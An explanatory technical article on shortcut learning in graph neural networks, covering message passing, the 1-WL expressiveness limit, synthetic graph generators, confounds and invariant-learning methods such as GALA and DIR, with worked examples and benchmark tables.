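# Controlled synthetic datasets for testing shortcut learning in graph neural networks

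## Graphs, graph neural networks and generated data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input and computes by passing information along its edges. Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, sort papers in citation networks and analyse financial transactions. Like other neural networks, a GNN can score well on a task by using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, which is called shortcut learning. Researchers can study this by training a GNN on graphs that a program generates, because whoever writes the program controls which features determine the right answer and which other features correlate with it.

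### Graphs and tasks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and the degree of a node is its number of neighbours. A graph is regular if every node has the same degree. A graph is connected if a path of edges leads from any node to any other. Nodes can also have features, which are lists of numbers such as a code for an atom's chemical element.

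Nodes have no natural order, so the same graph can appear under many numberings. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one gives exactly the edges of the other. A GNN should return the same answer for both.

In a node-level task, the network predicts a label for each node, such as the research field of each paper in a citation network. In a graph-level task, it predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

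### One layer, by hand

Most GNNs work by message passing: in each layer, every node updates its state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, split the layer into two functions. AGGREGATE turns the neighbours' states into a single summary, and COMBINE merges that summary with the node's own state. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, give a basic version, which for states that are single numbers reads

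h′(v) = σ( w₁ · h(v) + w₂ · Σ h(u) ), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v.

Here h(v) is the current state of node v, initially its feature, and h′(v) is its new state. Training sets the two weights, w₁ for the node itself and w₂ for its neighbours, and all nodes share them. σ is a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take four nodes. A, B and C form a triangle, and D hangs from C by a single edge, so the degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1. Let A have the feature 1, D the feature 2, and B and C the feature 0. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 in both layers, nothing goes negative and ReLU has no effect:

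| Node | Neighbours | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 2·1 + (0 + 0) = 2 | 2·2 + (1 + 3) = 8 |
| B | A, C | 0 | 2·0 + (1 + 0) = 1 | 2·1 + (2 + 3) = 7 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 | 2·0 + (1 + 0 + 2) = 3 | 2·3 + (2 + 1 + 4) = 13 |
| D | C | 2 | 2·2 + 0 = 4 | 2·4 + 3 = 11 |
| Sum | | 3 | 10 | 39 |

Each layer carries information one edge further. If A's feature were 0 instead of 1, D would still have the value 4 after the first layer, since A is two edges away. After the second layer, D would have 10 instead of 11.

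For a node-level task, the network predicts from the individual node values. For a graph-level task, a pooling step (also called a readout) first combines all the node values into one summary of the graph. The simplest pooling step is the sum, shown in the bottom row. A final layer with its own weights then converts the summary into a prediction.

The 10 in that row can also be calculated with a shorter formula. Each feature enters the sum once with weight w₁ and once per neighbour with weight w₂, so the total after one layer is w₁ · Σ x(v) + w₂ · Σ deg(v) · x(v), where x(v) is the feature of v and deg(v) its degree. Here that is 2·3 + 1·(2·1 + 1·2) = 10. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) base their mathematical analysis in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* on this form. It holds for one layer without the non-linear step, where the edges affect the output only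 through the degrees. Such a network could not detect the triangle, but it could easily pick up a difference in degree between two classes of graphs.

The named architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages a node's state with those of its neighbours before applying one set of weights. Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the states and passes the result through a small neural network. They preferred sums because a sum can preserve how many neighbours of each kind a node has, whereas an average keeps only the proportions and a maximum keeps neither.

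### The hexagon and the two triangles

Some pairs of graphs look identical to every network of this type, whatever its weights. The standard way to find them is the 1-WL test, a colour-refinement procedure named after Weisfeiler and Leman that predates neural networks on graphs. Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants*, give it as a short loop:

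1. Colour each node by its feature. If there are no features, all nodes start with the same colour.
2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and on the collection of its neighbours' old colours, with repeats counted. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both of these match.
3. Repeat until a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes any further.

Two graphs that end with different numbers of nodes in some colour cannot be isomorphic. If the numbers agree for every colour, the test has failed to tell the graphs apart, and they may or may not be isomorphic.

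With the features removed from the four-node graph above, the first round separates the nodes by degree, so A and B share a colour and C and D each have their own. The second round changes nothing, because A and B have neighbours with the same colours. A path of four nodes would end with one colour for its two nodes of degree 1 and another for its two nodes of degree 2, so the test distinguishes the two graphs.

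A hexagon and a graph made of two separate triangles each have six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2. All twelve nodes start with the same colour, and each has two neighbours of that colour, so no round of the test splits them into different groups. The test ends with six nodes of that one colour in each graph, though only the hexagon is connected.

A GNN can't distinguish the two graphs either. If every node has the feature 1 and the weights are the same as before, each node gets 2·1 + (1 + 1) = 4, and the sum over six nodes is 24 for both graphs. After a second layer, each node has 16 and both sums are 96. Other weights change the sums, but they are always equal for the two graphs.

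Morris and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If two nodes share a 1-WL colour after t rounds, they have the same state after t layers of any message-passing network that starts from the same features. They also showed that a network with suitable weights can match the test exactly. Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding limit for whole graphs. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), adding layers does not remove the limit, because it comes from the architecture. More layers bring in information from further away, but on the hexagon and the triangles that information is the same at every node. As a result, a standard GNN without informative features cannot count triangles or connected components.

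Making the nodes distinguishable does help. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, work through this same pair of graphs. They give each node a random number between 0 and 1, so that with probability one no two nodes share a value. A three-step walk can return to its starting node in a triangle, so that the node's number appears again, but not in a hexagon. A message-passing network can in principle detect this difference.

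The drawback is that the output now depends on the random numbers as well as on the graph. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that such a network can give isomorphic graphs different answers. The answers match only on average over the random draws. Networks that pass messages between groups of nodes instead of single nodes can also go beyond 1-WL, but they need more memory and computing time as the groups get larger.

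How much the 1-WL limit matters depends on the data. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, found that 1-WL could identify almost all the graphs in most of the standard datasets tested. The limit is more likely to matter for generated graphs. If a researcher gives every node the same feature and matches the two classes in size and degree, the result may be classes that no standard GNN can separate. A network that fails on such a dataset has not necessarily taken a shortcut.

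### Three recipes for random graphs

Generated datasets often start from a random-graph model, which is a recipe that yields a different graph on each run while its overall statistics stay about the same. The researcher can use the result as it is, or attach to it a small subgraph that determines the label. Three models recur:

- An Erdős–Rényi graph has n nodes, and each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability p, independently of all other pairs. The degrees bunch around their average, p(n − 1), and nodes with far more neighbours than that are practically absent.
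- A Barabási–Albert graph grows from a small number m₀ of starting nodes: each new node brings m edges and attaches them preferentially to nodes that already have many, with probability proportional to their degree. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, showed that this produces a few heavily connected hubs, with the share of nodes of degree k falling off roughly as 1/k³.
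- A stochastic block model has n nodes, a probability for each community that a node lands in it, and a table W of edge probabilities for every pair of communities. Abbe (2017), in *Community detection and stochastic block models*, draws an example with 1,000 nodes in five equal communities and edge probabilities of 1/50 inside a community and 1/1000 between communities, so that a typical node has about four neighbours in its own community and fewer than one outside it.

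The method used to generate the graphs can reveal their labels. If one class came from the Erdős–Rényi model and the other from the Barabási–Albert model, hubs would usually be enough to tell them apart, whatever the label was supposed to mean.

### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut learning" comes from work on neural networks in general, much of it on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows well except in unusual places, such as on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, and the classifiers had come to rely on it.

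Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their paper used the term "shortcut learning" to bring together problems already known by other names. These included dataset bias, unintended cue learning in animal psychology, and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In another of the paper's examples, rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze were actually smelling the paint.

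Ordinary training offers little protection. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the network f that makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible. For m graphs G₁, …, Gₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, that means minimising

(1/m) · Σ ℓ( f(Gᵢ), yᵢ ),

where ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. The average depends only on the predictions. Two rules that give the same predictions on the training set have the same average error, even if one of them looks at the cow and the other at the grass. Which of the two a network ends up with depends on other things, such as its architecture and which rule is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, favours simple functions. Grass may well be simpler to detect than a cow.

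### Why generate the data

The program that generates a synthetic dataset contains everything that correlates with the label, whereas nobody can list all such correlations in a set of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the advantage with a toy set of images, each containing a star or a moon. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A small network did very well on new images made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance level once the shapes could appear anywhere, so it had learned position rather than shape. The test is conclusive because the researchers had created the link between position and label themselves and could remove it.

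Graphs can be generated in the same way. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues generated a task whose labels depend only on the node features, then kept the features fixed and drew the edges from different random-graph models. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in accuracy must come from the edges, which have no bearing on the label.

Generators can also produce kinds of graphs that the usual benchmarks leave out. In *GraphWorld*, Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers were judging new GNNs on only about five datasets. They generated more than a million datasets for each of three tasks, varying settings such as how much more likely edges are within a community than between communities. The ranking of the architectures changed sharply on graphs unlike the standard ones.

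The hexagon and the triangles illustrate this control. Suppose a program generates equal numbers of hexagons, labelled "connected", and triangle pairs, labelled "not connected". It colours all six nodes red in 90% of the hexagons and blue in the rest, and does the reverse for the triangle pairs. A standard GNN cannot detect the difference in shape, but it can use colour alone to classify 90% of the graphs correctly. On new graphs with random colours, its accuracy will fall to 50%. The researcher can work out both figures from the design before training. If the researcher then adds a random number to each node and changes nothing else, the shape becomes detectable in principle, and a second training run can test whether the network uses it or still relies on colour.

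## The intended property, confounds and shortcuts

In the example of the coloured hexagons and triangle pairs, connectedness is the intended property, meaning the feature that defines a graph's label and that the researcher wants the network to learn. Colour is a confound, a feature that correlates with the label in a dataset but isn't part of the label's definition. A confound becomes a shortcut only when a trained network relies on it, so one network may use a confound as a shortcut while another trained on the same dataset does not use it.

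*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, gives nearly the same definitions. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Which features are relevant depends on the task. In photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, the background is spurious when the label describes the bird and relevant when the label describes the habitat. The strength of the correlation does not affect whether it is spurious. If every hexagon in a training set were red and every triangle pair blue, colour would still be a confound, although no training graph could distinguish colour from shape.

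In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two other variables, and the survey recommends reserving the word for that meaning. Here, "confound" has the looser meaning common in machine learning. The intended property is itself often a confounder in the causal sense, as the diagram below shows.

### The causal diagram

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, describe a labelled graph with four variables. C is the part that determines the label, S is the rest of the graph, G is the whole graph and Y is the label. The arrows show what produces what:

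- C → Y: the intended part alone determines the label.
- C → G ← S: the two parts together make up the graph.
- C ⇠⇢ S: the two parts may depend on each other.

Confounds come from the link between C and S. If the generator draws C and S independently, S carries no information about the label Y. If C influences S (for example, if the generator usually attaches house-shaped motifs to trees), S correlates with Y even though no arrow connects them. A common cause of C and S also produces this correlation. That cause can be the environment, which is a setting of the generator in which confounds have a particular relation to the label.

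Based on the diagram, we can also say that a network relies on S if its prediction changes when we draw a new S and hold C fixed. We can run this test at will when a program builds each graph from two pieces.

### What S can add once C is known

In this diagram Y is independent of S given C. Among graphs with the same C, knowing S does not help to predict the label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, treat this as one of two cases. Leaving out random noise, and writing E for the environment, they define them as follows:

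- Fully informative invariant features (FIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(C, E).
- Partially informative invariant features (PIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(Y, E).

The two cases differ because the label is noisy. If C determined Y exactly, S would add no information about Y in either case. But suppose the label disagrees with C in 25% of graphs, and the generator then chooses S to match this noisy label in 90% of all graphs, whether or not the label agrees with C. Take a graph whose C points to class + and whose S points to class −. For the label to be +, C must be right and S wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. For the label to be −, C must be wrong and S right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The label is three times as likely to be −, so the most accurate rule follows S whenever C and S conflict.

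This changes what we can infer about training when a model relies on a shortcut. In the PIIF case, ERM can learn the shortcut because using it helps minimize training risk, and more data from the same distribution won't correct this. In the FIIF case, S adds no information about the label beyond what C provides, so a network that can extract C can't improve its training accuracy by using S.

A classifier may still use S even when C alone determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the two names, gives a small example. Let C and S each be 0 or 1, let the label equal C, and let S usually agree with C. A classifier adds C + 0.5·S and predicts class 1 if the total exceeds 0.75. It classifies all four combinations correctly: the totals are 1.5 and 1 when C is 1, and 0.5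 and 0 when C is 0. But if S can be a larger number at test time, such as a count of rings, then C = 0 and S = 2 gives a total of 1 and the wrong answer. Adding training environments where S is still 0 or 1 does not help, even if there are infinitely many, because the classifier is perfect in all of them. Redrawing S exposes the problem only if the new values go beyond the range in training.

Ahuja and colleagues think that most human-labelled datasets are FIIF, since a person labelling a coloured digit looks at the digit and not the colour. Invariant learning methods try to keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. A well-known example, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), improved on ERM by 50% on coloured digits with PIIF labels but did no better than ERM on an FIIF version of the same digits. A good result on one kind of generated data is therefore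 weak evidence about the other. FIIF and PIIF can also occur together, with S depending on both C and Y.

### Failures that are not shortcuts

A low test score can have other causes. Geirhos and colleagues' taxonomy of decision rules helps to sort them: Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that fail even on the training data, rules that fit the training data but not new data from the same source, and rules that fail only when the source changes. Shortcuts are of the last sort. For a generated dataset, the comparison looks roughly like this:

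| Failure | Training graphs | New graphs, same generator | New graphs, S unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | High accuracy | High | Much lower |
| Network cannot express the property, and there is no confound | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Too little data | High | Lower, but rises with more training graphs | Similarly low |
| Fitting noise | Higher than C allows | Lower | Lower |

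The case in the bottom row requires noisy labels or a very flexible network. If 25% of labels disagree with C and there is no confound, no rule based on C can exceed 75% accuracy on a large dataset. Training accuracy near 100% then means that the network has memorised individual graphs, including their wrong labels. A small dataset can produce a similar gap between training and test accuracy without any wrong labels, because many different rules fit the few graphs in it. Training on more graphs from the same generator can test whether dataset size is the cause.

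Shortcut learning and limited expressive power can also occur together. On the coloured hexagons, a standard GNN takes a shortcut by relying on colour, but the 1-WL limit prevents it from learning the intended property anyway. To test whether a network *prefers* a confound, researchers first need to check that it can learn the intended property when the confound is absent.

Methods against shortcuts can make the network discard part of C as well as S, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call over-invariance in *DivIL*. For example, if C consists of a star and a house, the network might keep only the house, which may be enough on the training data but not at test time. In simulations with eight intended and eight spurious input dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that IRM and a related method picked up some intended dimensions much more weakly than others. Over-invariance lowers the test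 score, as a shortcut would, but redrawing S would leave the predictions unchanged.

### Trees and edge counts

This is straightforward when C and S are separate pieces, but harder when the suspected confound follows from the intended property.

A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A connected graph on n nodes is a tree exactly when it has n − 1 edges. Suppose the task is to tell trees from other graphs. Counting edges is easy for a GNN. If every node has the feature 1, the one-layer formula from earlier gives w₁·n + w₂·2m for a graph with m edges, because the degrees add up to 2m. With w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 1, the output is 2(m − n), which is −2 for every tree and at least 0 for every other connected graph.

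| Graph on four nodes | Edges | Output | Tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 3 | −2 | Yes |
| Triangle with the fourth node attached | 4 | 0 | No |
| Triangle and a separate fourth node | 3 | −2 | No |

If the dataset contains only connected graphs, the third row never occurs and this network is always right, because having n − 1 edges is then equivalent to being a tree. If disconnected graphs do occur, edge count is a confound. For example, if half the graphs are trees and a tenth of the others have exactly n − 1 edges, the network scores 95% without any information about whether a graph is connected. Its weights are the same in both cases, so whether it has taken a shortcut depends on which graphs the task covers. A definition of the intended property is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that range.

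Writing the intended property in formal logic makes its definition exact, but does not by itself prevent the positive and negative graphs from differing in other ways, such as edge count. *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (2026) defines 16 properties this way, including reflexivity (every node has an edge to itself), and uses a program called the Alloy Analyzer to search for graphs that fit each specification. One family of datasets covers 11 graph sizes per property, for a total of 176 datasets. Each dataset for the larger sizes has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples.

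Even with disconnected graphs in the data, edge count is a different sort of confound from colour. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, worked out the distinction for text, using two probabilities from the study of causation:

- The probability of necessity: in an example that has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if the feature changes?
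- The probability of sufficiency: in an example that has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" in a sentence that contradicts another scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because removing it usually removes the contradiction, while adding it elsewhere need not create one. Edge count in the tree task also scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Changing the number of edges in a tree while keeping its nodes always produces a non-tree, but a graph with n nodes and n − 1 edges is not necessarily a tree. For example, a triangle plus an isolated node has four nodes and three edges.

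Redrawing S with C fixed does not work as a test here, because a perfect tree detector must change its answer when a tree gains an edge. The researcher can instead hold the edge count at n − 1 and vary the label, comparing trees with disconnected graphs of the same size. This introduces new differences, which can have a large effect on accuracy. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, for reliance on word overlap between two sentences, using two sets of examples in which high overlap pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was 93.6% on one set and 56.2% on the other, which also required grammatical knowledge that was rare in the training data. In the tree test, if every disconnected graph had a node without neighbours, a network could pass by detecting that node, without having learned connectedness.

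### Two-piece graphs

Up to this point the researcher has known which part of the graph is C. The network has only graphs and labels to go on, and with only those it may be impossible to work out which part the researcher intended. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, make this precise with a very simple generator, which they call two-piece graphs:

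1. Draw the label Y, either +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Choose the piece C to match the label, except that with probability α it is the piece for the opposite label. Choose the piece S in the same way, with probability β of a mismatch.
3. Join the two pieces at random.

The parameter α acts as label noise. Since both labels are equally common, choosing C first and then mislabelling a fraction α of the graphs would give the same data. S follows the noisy label, which makes this a PIIF dataset. An environment is a pair (α, β), where α is the same in every environment and β varies. C counts as the intended part only because its relation to the label is stable across environments, whatever C looks like.

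This example uses two environments, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), with the same number of graphs from each. The table gives the share of graphs in which each piece matches the label.

| Environment | Both match | Only C matches | Only S matches | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Pooled | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

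When the environments are kept separate, it is easy to tell which piece is stable. C matches the label in 80% of graphs in both, whereas S matches in 90% of the first and 70% of the second. In the pooled data, each piece matches in 80% of graphs, and the bottom row is exactly what a single environment (0.2, 0.2) would produce. Swapping C and S leaves that row unchanged, so the pooled data could equally have come from the environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), where S is the stable piece.

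Chen and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. They show that two sets of training environments can have the same joint distribution of graphs and labels but different intended parts. Any learning algorithm that has only the pooled data fails on at least one of the two sets, however large the dataset. It receives the same distribution from both, so it picks the same part, which can be right for only one of them.

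It may look as if the trouble came from the two pieces being equally strong, but it does not. In an earlier example from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, one feature matches the label in 75% of the pooled data and the other in 85%. Either could be the stable one:

| | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| First feature intended | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
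| Second feature intended | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

Pooling gives the same distribution for both rows. Lin and colleagues proved that a rival account of this kind exists for data from a much wider class of generators, and they tested the example on images of coloured digits. The intended feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other, with the percentages as above. The confound agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images.

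| Method | Has environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF and EIIL both use the mistakes of a first, biased model to decide what a second model should learn. EIIL relied on shape in both datasets, though its result on the first looks like a success. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did reasonably well on both.

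An algorithm also can't always make up for missing environments by generating its own. Some methods, such as DIR, split each graph into an estimated C and an estimated S, recombine pieces from different graphs, and keep the label that came with the estimated C. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if the estimate swaps C and S. Starting from the environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), the true S keeps its label and its average noise of 0.15, while the true C is paired with random labels. The new environment is therefore (0.5, 0.15), in which the true C carries no information about the label.

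### Two assumptions that might help

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions under which learning should be possible without environment labels.

The first, variation sufficiency, requires that for every spurious part there are two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while C's relation stays the same. Some such condition is necessary, because if S is as stable as C across all the training environments, a model cannot distinguish them even with environment labels. Researchers can easily meet the condition in a generated dataset by using two values of β. It is hard to meet with graphs collected from the world, because every confound must have varied, including those nobody has noticed, and a confound that arises from a procedure used throughout data collection will not have. Researchers also cannot check the condition from pooled data, because two environments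 with β at 0.1 and 0.3 look exactly like one with β at 0.2.

The second assumption, variation consistency, concerns whether C or S correlates more strongly with the label. As printed, it requires only that the two correlations differ in strength within each environment. The environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) meet that condition, although they are the paper's own example of an impossible case. The surrounding explanation suggests a stricter condition, that S is stronger than C in all environments or weaker in all of them. This excludes the example, since S is stronger in the first environment and weaker in the second. The stricter condition is also plausible for some real data, such as molecules, where Chen and colleagues think the way chemists collect data makes it unlikely that the stronger correlation would switch between a functional group and the molecule's scaffold.

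Even the stricter version is not enough. Chen and colleagues write that it resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the percentages above contradict this. If the first feature is the intended one, the confound is stronger in both environments (80% and 90% against 75%). If the second is, the confound is weaker in both (80% and 70% against 85%). The order is consistent across environments in either case, and the pooled data are still identical. The same construction works for any two unequal strengths, by keeping either one fixed across environments and varying the other by less than the gap between them.

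We could tell the intended part from S if we knew which was more closely tied to the label. Several methods assume which one is. CIGA, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes that the intended part is at least as closely tied to the label as S. DisC, another method for graphs, is designed for cases where S is more closely tied to the label.

### GALA

Chen and colleagues' 2023 method, Graph invAriant Learning Assistant (GALA), is supposed to handle both cases. It works in four steps:

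1. Train an assistant network with ERM, so that it picks up whatever predicts the label best.
2. Divide the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network to extract a subgraph from each graph. The training objective rewards similar subgraphs from graphs that have the same label but different assistant predictions, and dissimilar ones from graphs that have different labels but the same assistant prediction.
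4. Predict the label from the extracted subgraph.

Suppose C matches the label in 75% of graphs and S in 85%, and the assistant relies entirely on S. Then S matches the label in every graph the assistant gets right and in none it gets wrong, while C matches in 75% of each group. Within a class, C is what the two groups have in common, so the third step should find it.

If C is the stronger piece and the assistant relies entirely on it, the same steps would discard C and keep S. Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant will not rely on C alone, because ERM learns both parts when the intended one dominates. Besides the two assumptions, their theorem that GALA finds C also requires that the dominant spurious parts in the two groups share no information once the label is known. In effect, the groups must already be divided according to S. Whether they are depends on how the assistant behaves,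 and the pooled label statistics cannot guarantee it.

The experiments used a three-class version of the two-piece graphs, in which the network must identify which of three motifs (house, cycle or crane) a graph contains. Each dataset had 9,000 training graphs, averaging about 26 nodes, and 3,000 test graphs in which S was unrelated to the label. The column headings give the strengths of C and S in training, and the entries are test accuracies in per cent. The oracle row is an upper reference.

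| Method | C 0.8, S 0.6 | C 0.8, S 0.7 | C 0.8, S 0.9 | C 0.7, S 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

ERM's score falls by 24 points between the second column and the third, although C is equally informative in both. The drop is expected there because the rule with the fewest training errors follows C while C is the stronger piece, and follows S once S is stronger. A network that used S alone would score about 33% on the test graphs, so the ERM network, at 51.4%, must still have used C to some extent.

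CIGA does well when its assumption about the stronger part holds and fails otherwise. MoleOOD and GIL, which try to infer the missing environments, do little or no better than ERM when S dominates. DisC was meant for that case but still does worse than ERM; Chen and colleagues think it destroys too much of what the network has learned. GALA is the only method that stays above 70% throughout.

That is a large improvement, but it cannot get around the impossibility result, so something other than the pooled training data must explain the difference between the methods. One candidate is the validation set, which researchers use to choose among versions of a trained network. Chen and colleagues generated theirs with a weaker confound than the training set: where S had strength 0.9 in training, it had 0.7 in validation. A version that relies on S loses accuracy on such a set, so choosing the best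 scorer favours versions that rely on C, and the validation set works as a second environment. Another candidate is the shape of the pieces, since C was always the motif, and motifs may be easier or harder to learn than the graphs around them. Exchanging the two roles, as Lin and colleagues did with shape and colour, and drawing the validation graphs from the same distribution as the training graphs would remove both advantages. GALA would then have to fail on either the original dataset or the one with the roles exchanged.

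## Shortcuts planted in graph structure

The two-piece graphs of the last section had noisy labels, so predicting from S can be the most accurate choice. The best-known dataset of this kind without label noise is Spurious-Motif, which Wu and colleagues created to test their method DIR. A small motif determines the label, and the confound is the type of base graph around it.

### How Spurious-Motif works

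The generator makes each training graph in three steps:

1. Pick one of three motifs with equal probability: a cycle, a house (a square with a triangle for a roof) or a crane. The motif fixes the label.
2. Pick one of three base graphs: a tree, a ladder (two parallel paths with rungs between them) or a wheel (a ring of nodes around a hub).
3. Join the two.

Each motif has its own assigned base. If we number the motifs C = 0, 1, 2 and the bases S = 0, 1, 2 so that assigned pairs share a number, the probabilities in step 2 are

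P(S) = b if S = C, and (1 − b)/2 if S ≠ C.

Here b is the bias strength. With b = 0.9 and trees assigned to houses, 90% of the houses come with a tree, 5% with a ladder and 5% with a wheel. With b = 1/3, the three bases are equally likely for every motif, so the dataset is balanced. In the test graphs the base is always random, whatever b was in training. The dataset has 9,000 training graphs, 3,000 validation graphs and 6,000 test graphs.

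A classifier can use only the base and predict the class of the motif assigned to it. Since the motifs are equally common, each base occurs in the training graphs with probability (1/3) · (b + (1 − b)/2 + (1 − b)/2) = 1/3. A share b of the training graphs with a given base therefore has the assigned motif, so the classifier's training accuracy is b. Its test accuracy is 1/3, while a classifier that uses only the motif is correct on every training and test graph.

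| b | Base only, training | Training graphs that contradict the base (expected) | Base only, test | Motif only, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.3% | 6,000 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4,500 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2,700 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 900 | 33.3% | 100% |

A network that can detect the motif but relies on the base is therefore using the easier cue, even though the motif is more accurate. This is the FIIF case from the last section. At b = 0.9, a network that has learned to use the base classifies 8,100 of the 9,000 training graphs correctly, and only the other 900 provide much training signal for learning the motif.

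The test score alone can't show that a network followed the base, because following the base and guessing both give an expected accuracy of one third. If a network uses the motif in a fraction m of the test graphs, and the base or guesswork in the rest, its expected accuracy is m + (1 − m)/3. A score of 60% then implies m = 0.4, but not how the other 60% of the graphs divide between base and guesswork. Accuracy on new graphs from the training distribution would distinguish the two.

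The design also assumes that the two pieces can be separated without damaging either. Wu and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. Each graph contains several copies of one motif, and the confound is whether the copies are arranged in a line or a ring. Cutting the ring to remove the confound may also destroy part of a motif.

### DIR and the 2022 results

DIR, short for "discovering invariant rationales", is the recombination method from the last section. In more detail, it works like this:

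1. A first GNN gives every edge a score between 0 and 1. On Spurious-Motif, DIR keeps the 25% of edges with the highest scores as its estimate of C, and treats the rest as S.
2. DIR stores the estimated S parts of all the graphs and pairs each estimated C with S parts from other graphs.
3. One classifier predicts the label from the estimated C, and another predicts it from the estimated S. During training, DIR multiplies the C prediction by a rescaled version of the S prediction.
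4. Training minimises the average error over the different S parts, plus a constant λ times the variance of that error.

At test time, only the C classifier makes the prediction. The variance term penalises rules whose error depends on which S is present. A rule based only on the true C has the same error with every S, so the term adds no penalty.

The multiplication in step 3 changes how much each graph counts in training. If the S classifier has learned that trees go with houses, it raises the combined score for "house" when a house sits on a tree. The error is then small, and the C classifier learns little from that graph. When a house sits on a wheel, the S classifier lowers the score, so the error is larger and the graph counts for more. At b = 0.9, this gives extra weight to the 900 graphs that don't follow the usual pairing of shape and base.

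The S classifier seems to learn the planted correlation. Wu and colleagues measured its uncertainty at b = 0.9 as 0.529, while an even spread over three classes would give ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An observer who knew the base and the value of b would have an uncertainty of −0.9 · ln 0.9 − 2 · 0.05 · ln 0.05 ≈ 0.39, not far below the classifier's.

These were the test accuracies in per cent, averaged over at least five runs:

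| Method | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

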